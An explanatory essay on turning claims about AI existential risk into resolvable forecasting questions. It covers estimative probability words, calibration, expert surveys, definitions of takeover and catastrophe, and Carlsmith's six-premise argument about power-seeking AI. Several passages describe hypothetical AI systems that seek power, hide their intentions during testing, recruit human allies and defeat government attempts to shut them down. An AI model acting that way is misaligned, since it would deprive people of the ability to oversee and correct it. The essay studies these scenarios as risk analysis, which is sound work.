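# Turning claims about AI existential risk into concrete questions with probabilities

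## What it means to put a probability on an AI catastrophe

P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. The term moved into the mainstream in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. People in the AI industry had traded such numbers for years, and the New York Times wrote about the habit in 2023, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several estimates for readers new to the subject, ranging from 99.99%, given by AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust."

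A spread that wide comes partly from disagreement about facts and partly from different definitions of "doom". Some people mean human extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Someone who gives 30% for loss of control may agree on every point with someone who gives 3% for extinction. Sources can also differ on which outcome a person's estimate refers to. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts 10–25% on a catastrophic outcome, while *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives his estimate as 25% for human extinction within the next few decades.

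The usual remedy is to operationalise the claim, which means restating it so that observers could later agree whether it came true. The idea predates concern about AI, and much of the evidence for it comes from intelligence agencies, where even words much milder than "doom" caused problems for analysts.

### Words that hide a number

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words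 of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes this as perhaps the worse discovery, because his colleagues had worked on the text together and still had not understood one another.

Kent's answer was a chart that matched five verbal expressions to five ranges of probability. The chart left out "possible". Kent wanted analysts to use that word only for events they could not assign odds to, and never to modify it with an adjective. Some colleagues resisted, and one accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision".

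In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage they attached to each expression in a list. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. The table compares the analysts' answers with Kent's bands and the results of a later survey, *Perception of Probability Words*.

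| Expression | Kent's band | Analysts' commonest answer (share within 10 points of it) | Middle half of answers, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 90% (99%) | 90–98% |
| Probable, probably | 63–87% | 75% (90%) | 60–75% |
| Likely | same as "probable" | 70% (83%) | 65–75% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | – | 50% |
| Unlikely | same as "probably not", 20–40% | 20% (80%) | 10–30% |
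| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | – | – |
| Could | no odds | 50% (60%) | – |
| Possibly | no odds | 50% (53%) | – |
| Serious possibility | ruled out | 60% (49%) | – |

So Kent's anecdote concerns an unusually ambiguous phrase. People interpret "likely" fairly consistently, although two people who both call an event likely may still differ by twenty percentage points. They interpret "could", the verb in "AI could kill us all", much less consistently. The table has another gap that matters more for catastrophes, because Kent's lowest band stops at 2% and the only term below it is "impossibility". Much of the argument about AI concerns probabilities this low, where a speaker who means one in a thousand and one who means one in fifty have the same few words to choose from.

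Scott Barclay and colleagues published a similar test in 1977. They gave 23 NATO military officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, a set of sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, and asked what percentage each one conveyed. Heuer (1999), in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, compares the answers with Kent's ranges. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely over the other expressions. The sample was small, and Wark found more agreement in a larger one. But Heuer also describes an analyst and a colleague who had worked on the same article and believed they agreed about its statement that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". When asked for a number, the analyst, who had written the statement, said about 30%, and the colleague said about 80%.

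Vague words can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. Heuer argued for months with a colleague over whether an important source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under hostile control. When they finally gave numbers, each meant at least 51%, and the argument stopped. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency had wondered why analysts could not do what weather forecasters did. By January 1976 the agency was trying out percentages in its reports.

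### What the number means

A weather forecaster, though, has the advantage of a long record of similar days. Heuer separates statistical probabilities, which come from counting how often something has happened, from subjective probabilities. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, and every p(doom) is one. For example, someone whose probability for an event is 0.25 should be willing to pay up to 25 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens.

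Shendruk's main objection to such numbers is that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a century of safety data, whereas p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". That description is correct, but stating a hunch as a percentage lets others check it against the same person's other estimates. A person who gives 10% to extinction from AI by 2050 cannot consistently give 5% to extinction from any cause by 2050, or 12% to extinction from AI by 2040. Phrases such as "a real danger" and "a serious possibility" are too vague to check this way. Even estimates that pass this check may all be wrong.

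A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an everyday case: if the Democrats win the next election, how does that change the chance of a stock market crash? For AI, suppose a person puts 40% on human-level AI arriving by 2050, 10% on a catastrophe by 2050 if it does arrive, and nothing on a catastrophe if it does not. The overall probability is then

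P(catastrophe) = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04.

This person could honestly give a p(doom) of 10% or 4%. The gap is larger in some real data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a roughly twelvefold difference due only to the assumption about progress.

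A forecaster is well calibrated if, across many forecasts, events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. If only thirteen out of twenty such events happen, the forecaster is overconfident, as most people are. Heuer cites experiments in which participants gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true figure, and the figure fell outside it 40 to 50% of the time. Professional experience does not seem to prevent this. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials had strong incentives to be accurate, but they were overwhelmingly overconfident. An AI expert's confidence in a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right.

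The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Unlike calibration alone, the score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. A forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is somewhat underconfident but scores 0.01.

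### The parts of a question

All of this requires a question that can be resolved one way or the other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed early that expert forecasters are often extremely vague and seldom have to answer for it. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) summarises the two requirements he settled on, which are that a forecast must be tied to an objective measure and have a deadline. "The economy of Ruritania may soon be facing a currency crisis" meets neither requirement. A claim about AI needs a little more detail, because people can agree that a disaster occurred and still dispute whether AI caused it. The table shows how the five parts of a well-formed question apply to Hubinger's post and to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about mass deaths.

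| Part | Hubinger's post | Forecasting Research Institute's question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: what would have to happen | All humans die | More than 10% of people die |
| Cause: what must have brought it about | AI, by any route | An AI-related catastrophe |
| Date: the deadline | "Within the next decade" | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Resolution criteria: the written rules for deciding the answer | None | Deaths among those alive at the start of a five-year period, counted at its end |
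| Probability | More than 10% | Median expert, if AI progress is slow: 0.08%, 1% and 2% for the three dates |

Hubinger's sentence is better than most because it has an outcome, a date and a number, but it has no rule for ambiguous cases. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a deadly virus, two people who both accept "more than 10%" might disagree about whether AI or the terrorists killed the victims.

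A forecast's deadline is easily lost when people repeat it. Within about a week of the post, Shendruk was describing it as a forecast for 2030, which cuts the period by more than half. How much this matters depends on how the risk builds up over time, and people's intuitions about that are poor. In a chapter on errors in estimating probabilities, Heuer says that an event with a 5% chance of happening in the coming month has a 60% chance of happening over a year, which is twelve times 5%. If the monthly chance stays at 5%, the correct figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Without a deadline, 5% and 46% could therefore describe the same belief, one over a month and the other over a year.

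### From a show of hands to standing panels

Researchers were asking about AI risk long before they asked for percentages. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming", but we can't tell from these words what probabilities they had in mind.

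*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which also describes Michie's poll, reports a survey that did ask for probabilities. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave the worst option 18%.

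That figure is conditional on such machines existing, it has no date, and the questionnaire's only explanation of existential catastrophe was "extremely bad". It also depends heavily on who replied. Only 170 people did, and 72 of them came from the general-intelligence conferences, where the mean answer was 24%. The mean was 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

Larger surveys of AI researchers followed, and they showed how much the answers depend on the definition, even with thousands of respondents. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report two medians from a single 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The descriptions sound similar, but the medians are 69 years apart. Part of the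 difference may be real, since automating every job requires companies to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But Sarma and colleagues add that changing the framing while keeping the definition fixed can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

In 2022, the team that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and practised forecasters could argue with one another before settling on their forecasts, rather than each giving one answer as in a survey. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on it, has argued for also repeating the questions over the years. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he points to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The institute's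 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now does something similar for AI, so that changes in opinion can be seen.

The newest panel consists entirely of leading AI models. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* has collected their weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks. Each model searches for evidence and gives a short rationale with its forecast. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers still have to learn how far that success carries over to less familiar kinds of questions. Forecasters, human or AI, have no past cases of extinction caused by AI to study, as they do with elections, and no one would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true.

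## Defining the outcome, the cause and the date

Forecasts of extinction are among the hardest AI forecasts to check, but a more common problem with public warnings is that listeners take the same warning to mean different events. Two statements made by professional AI safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 show how this happens. Both speakers chose their words with some care, yet within days other people were repeating something different.

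### Hubinger's decade and Christiano's "high risk"

Evan Hubinger wrote his post on 9 September in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes both men. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

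Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI actually kills everyone. Taken literally, though, "it" refers to the claim that AI *could* kill everyone, so the 10% would be the chance that AI becomes able to. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* has a headline that can be read either way. The two readings are very different. The United States and Russia, for example, have been able to kill hundreds of millions of people for decades and have not done so.

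The number is also imprecise, since "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. Maxwell's summary also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. If Hubinger had meant his number to carry that condition, his overall probability would be lower, because it would include the chance that safeguards arrive.

The deadline, "the next decade", most naturally means the ten years to September 2036, though it could also mean the 2030s. Coxon's deadline was earlier, and his post is the likely source of the confusion that followed. *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (The News International, 2026) gives Hubinger's deadline both as "within the decade" and as "within the next decade". *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) has people in the industry warning of extermination "within the decade", and Shendruk's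 "by 2030" fits the same pattern. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk before the end of 2030 is about 4.4% (1 − 0.9^0.43). Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so he would presumably put even less of the total in the early years.

Paul Christiano defined the outcome more precisely but was less exact about its probability. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he opened the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he then defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen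 trying to stop the US military.

Christiano counts a takeover even if everyone survives it, because it would end human self-determination, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Hubinger's forecast would come true if terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed everyone, even if no AI system was in charge. So neither man's probability sets a limit on the other's.

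Christiano clarified "high" by saying that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hopes that governments will slow development down, but he gave no figure for that case, saying only that the risk remains "exceptionally high". A few days later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These statements are reasonably consistent, since a constant yearly risk that adds up to 50% over three years is about 21% a year, and he expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

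By the next day, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) had presented a comparison between two round numbers as an estimate, although someone who believed 6% or 15% could have made the same comparison. The headline also identifies the speaker as a board member, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Wells's subtitle goes further and claims he said that AI "will probably kill most of us". The nearest remark that Wells quotes is that, for most people in the room, an AI accident is the most likely reason they will die, which could be true even if the probability of dying that way were well below 50%.

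### Which catastrophe to count

Forecasters also use outcomes other than extinction and takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute has used at least three others, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used another in its survey of 272 experts. The table lists these outcomes, each with a disaster that it leaves out.

| Outcome | What has to happen | A case that does not count |
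|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | A plague leaves 10,000 survivors |
| Takeover (Christiano) | AI systems are in charge and nobody can stop them | Terrorists kill billions with an AI-designed virus |
| Existential catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | Extinction, or a collapse starting before 2100 that keeps world GDP under $1 trillion a year, or population under one million, for a million years without a break | AI systems rule a rich and populous world |
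| Mass death (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | AI systems take over and kill few people |
| Catastrophic harm (Saeri and colleagues) | More than one million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage | A cyberattack costs $50 billion |
| Major harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | A driverless bus crash kills 40 people |

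The probability of an "AI disaster" can depend more on which outcome the term refers to than on which expert gives the estimate. For 2050, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance of a major harm event and a 1% to 5% chance of mass death, depending on how fast AI progresses.

The institute's definition of existential catastrophe looks peculiar because its researchers set out to write a different one. They needed a main outcome for a project that brought together people worried about AI and people who were sceptical. At first they wanted to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That covers extinction, permanent collapse and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which people survive but can never escape a terrible society. After several interviews with experts, the researchers still had no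 satisfactory resolution criteria for the dystopia. An observer can count people and measure output, but to confirm a dystopia would have to judge whether a society is bad enough to qualify and then show that nobody will ever reform it. The project's advisers who were worried about AI thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk, so the researchers left dystopia out.

What remains is easier to define but hardly easier to observe. The threshold of a trillion dollars is about a hundredth of world output in 2022, so falling below it would mean near-total economic collapse. Nobody could confirm for a million years that the collapse had lasted long enough, and it would not count if civilisation recovered after 900,000 years. Forecasters are presumably estimating the chance of a collapse so deep that recovery looks hopeless.

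The more serious objection is that AI could end human control without any collapse. One critic estimated that the definition captures only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expect from an AI takeover, because they expect the economy to expand massively under AI rule and whoever is in power to keep some humans around. For example, AI systems might kill billions of people while seizing control, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, enough to support a very large population. AI systems might also win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything without killing anyone. In both cases humanity would lose control over the future, but the institute's question would resolve as "no".

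If the critic's estimate is right, someone who puts 20% on an existential catastrophe from AI takeover should answer the institute's question with about 5%. The critic accepted that people may disagree about how bad a peaceful takeover would be, since everyone now alive could still live a full and comfortable life. So the argument is partly about values. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may not count a peaceful takeover as a catastrophe, but someone who cares about who controls the future will. The institute's definition suits neither of them well, since even billions of deaths can fail to meet it.

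As a check, the institute had also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans die within a five-year period before 2100. The median worried participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%, so the disagreement persisted under the new definition. The check also shows that the worried group expected a great deal of killing, contrary to the critic's picture of a typical takeover. But both questions rely on population or output, so a bloodless takeover would not count under either.

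The critic suggested asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The institute's researchers considered this a helpful start for future questions about takeover. The test is close to Christiano's definition and has the same weakness, because both depend on what *would* happen if someone tried something. The critic also wanted to exclude AI systems that people had deliberately chosen as successors and would not regret choosing. The critic admitted it was unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

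### A survey with ten kinds of catastrophe

By contrast, Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, made their definition broad enough to include dystopia. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

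For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, gives the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the named risk over the next five years, assuming that organisations and governments take no extra measures against AI risks. The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic physical harm means more than a million deaths or an existential threat to humanity. A loss of $100 billion, "authoritarian lock-in", a "total surveillance state" or a global breakdown of truth and trust also counts as catastrophic. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied.

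On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When asked to assume that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

The definition probably explains much of why these numbers are so high. The question does not require a single disaster, so a loss that builds up over five years can qualify. One expert rating discrimination by AI doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the damage below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, enough for biased decisions about loans and job applications to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but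 raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

The thresholds also don't match one another. On this scale, $100 billion in losses is equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question about a major harm event, the same sum is equivalent to 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe on this scale but would only just qualify for the Institute's question. Saeri and colleagues say that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, in which the threshold was about 800 million deaths and the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those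 tournaments also asked different people, so the gap in estimates can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

The 18 figures can't simply be combined into one chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could belong to several categories. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for instance, fits both of the top two. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the categories overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

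Public summaries of the survey lost some of this care, including the one on the team's own website. A heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which reads like a measurement, although the next sentence attributes the judgment to experts. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". But deaths were only one of ten ways to reach the top level, and the survey did not ask how much of the 21% came from deaths. Axios also told readers that its five leading risks would remain above 10% with mitigation, but one of them, competitive pressure between developers, fell to 7%.

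The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) made a different mistake. It said that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the 21.5% figure behind it is the average probability the experts gave, not the share who held that view. The average would be about the same if every expert gave about 21% or if a fifth of them were certain and the rest gave zero. The article's first sentence reports the figure correctly.

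### When AI counts as the cause

Even when a question has a clear outcome and a firm date, people can disagree about the cause. In its account of the panel's forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute describes mass death both as "AI-related" and as "directly caused by AI", and a war could fit the first phrase but not the second. The table applies three possible rules to four disasters, each assumed to kill a billion people.

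| Disaster | Rule: AI escaped human control | Rule: it would not have happened without AI | Rule: AI played some part |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system evades its operators and releases a virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists design a virus with an AI model's help | No | Only if they could not have managed without it | Yes |
| A faulty AI warning system reports a missile attack, and leaders launch a real one | No | Yes, if human analysts would have caught the error | Yes |
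| Two countries go to war over which of them will lead in AI | No | Yes, even if no AI system did anything | Yes, if either army uses AI |

The broadest rule soon stops being useful, because once armies, hospitals and power companies all run on AI, it will have played some part in almost anything that goes wrong, as electricity does now. Forecasters on the institute's panel who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI routes as substantial dangers in their own right. Two forecasters who disagree about this could expect the same wars and pandemics yet report very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

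Asking what would have happened without AI is a better rule, but someone has to specify the alternative. A participant in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave a medical example. Doctors estimate kidney function with a statistical formula, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The participant estimated the toll at dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover, it is unclear how many of those deaths the formula caused. A pandemic poses the same problem on a larger scale, because investigators would have to work out whether the terrorists could have built the virus from textbooks.

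The difference between the institute's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress gives a partial estimate of the risk that rapid progress adds. If the question covers catastrophes from any cause, nobody has to decide whether AI or the terrorists killed the victims. But the difference is a net figure, which also reflects any risk that rapid progress removes. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance of a catastrophe from any cause with slow progress and 11% with rapid progress. The three-point rise might consist of five points from new weapons minus two points from better vaccines. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs the three-point figure, while someone deciding how closely to guard against AI-designed weapons needs the five-point one.

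Even a good rule for resolving a forecast needs evidence, and a capable AI system might interfere with that evidence. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also described in his lectures an AI system that recruits human allies and sets people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people would not know whether AI had caused the crisis or whether a government or a technology company was abusing its power. The people resolving a forecast might not know either.

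### The two warnings as questions

Hubinger's claim is the easier one to rewrite. One version would be:

> Will every human die between 9 September 2026 and 8 September 2036 because of something an AI system did or helped people to do? The answer is yes only if some people would have survived without the AI system's actions or help, so a war does not count merely because it was fought over AI. Deliberate misuse and accidents both count. Forecasters should take into account any safeguards they expect.

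This settles the deadline and removes the doubt about "could", but it also makes choices Hubinger may not agree with. Maxwell describes his concern as AI systems that improve themselves until they threaten humanity's existence. If that is his only concern, terrorists with a virus should not count. He would also need to replace "more than 10%" with a single number. Because nobody could record a "yes", a forecaster might add a second question with the same rules about cause and date but a threshold of 10% of the population.

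Christiano's claim needs a visible sign that nobody can stop the AI systems. An attempt that fails would be one:

> Before December 2029, will the US or Chinese government try to shut down AI systems that are acting against its orders, and fail? The answer is yes if, 180 days after the attempt begins, the systems still control that country's armed forces, power grid or government communications, and no person or group can switch them off.

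The last condition rules out a coup by people who use AI. The question is stricter than Christiano's definition in one respect, because it excludes a takeover in which the AI systems are so persuasive or so well hidden that no government tries to resist. It is looser in another, because losing one country's power grid for six months is much less severe than losing the Earth. A panel of judges could apply Christiano's definition instead, but after a takeover the judges would be living under the AI systems they were judging, so a ruling that no takeover had happened would be weak evidence.

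Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only to a conditional version of the question, which begins "If AI development continues as rapidly as possible". The question also needs a rule for deciding whether that condition is met, for example that no government with a leading AI company on its territory imposes a binding limit on training before the deadline. Christiano has given no three-year figure for the unconditional version.

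## Breaking the claim into a chain of premises

Even a carefully worded question about an AI takeover gets only one number from each forecaster, and the number reveals nothing about the reasoning. One person may say 2% because they expect powerful AI to arrive late, and another because they expect people to control it easily. To tell them apart, a researcher can list the steps that lead to the catastrophe, ask how likely each step is if all the earlier ones happen, and multiply the answers. For three steps, the rule is

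P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The best-known chain of this kind for AI has six premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) used it to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that later invited other people to assign their own probabilities to his premises.

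### Six premises and a 5% total

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Such a system might seek power even if nobody wanted it to, because power helps with many goals.

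The table states the premises in plain words. It lists Carlsmith's probabilities alongside the range among twelve invited reviewers and the median answers of a panel of superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts. Each probability after the first is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| By 2070: | Carlsmith | Running product | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters |
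|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20–100% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 0.1–90% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 10–95% | 25% |
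| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50–100% | 40% |

The range for premise 6 leaves out one reviewer who may have misread it.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total equally. Carlsmith expects a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but thinks one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets might be much easier. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them, unless the systems hide their intentions. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a disaster that size could still fall far short of ending human control.

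He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He gave numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" would have made productive disagreement harder.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises. He mentions one possible reason for the increase in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. He was thinking of revising premise 5, because AI systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to do much worse. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10%, but so would many other changes. The new total therefore doesn't show which premises he revised, which is the kind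 of detail the six premises were supposed to make clear.

### What the breakdown reveals about disagreement

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half of them were 2% or less. The lowest, about one in five million, came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power. Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power is useful for most goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to those proofs.

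Some of the most useful disagreements don't show up in the totals. Two reviewers both arrived at 2%. One put only 10% on premise 1 but thought that, if the first three premises all came true, a trillion dollars of damage and then the loss of human control were quite likely. The other put 90% on premise 1 but only 10% on premise 4, largely because early failures would give people time to respond. Suppose both became certain that the systems in premise 1 were feasible. If they kept their other figures, the first reviewer's total would jump to about 17%, while the second's would rise only to 2.5%. They might revise the other figures too, since systems that arrive early leave less time to prepare, but the same news about AI progress should still affect their totals very differently.

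The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would have both the means and the motive to build dangerous systems, but far more optimistic about what would happen next. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for their review. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and submitted final answers in May 2023. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Combining their first three figures with his last three would give about 10%.

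Some of that optimism concerns values. They gave only 40% to premise 6, so they thought it more likely than not that a permanent loss of human power would not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considered this largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. But even with his 95% for premise 6, their total would be only 0.5%. Most of the gap between their total and his comes from premises 4 and 5, which concern whether people would prevent or contain a disaster.

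Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that smaller AI disasters probably would not prompt governments to prevent an existential one. He considers it unlikely that an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so a smaller disaster might never come. If one did, he expects governments to fail to act on the warning. He expected them to fail to stop risky virus experiments worldwide even after COVID-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked strong reactions. He thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares accepted that a disaster on that scale might change minds,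 but thought AI was unlikely to cause damage within such a narrow range.

This is a much better argument to have than one about whether p(doom) is 5% or 77%. It doesn't settle the matter, but evidence about how governments and companies respond to serious, non-catastrophic AI accidents could inform it.

### The multiple stage fallacy

The main objection to such chains is that they can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

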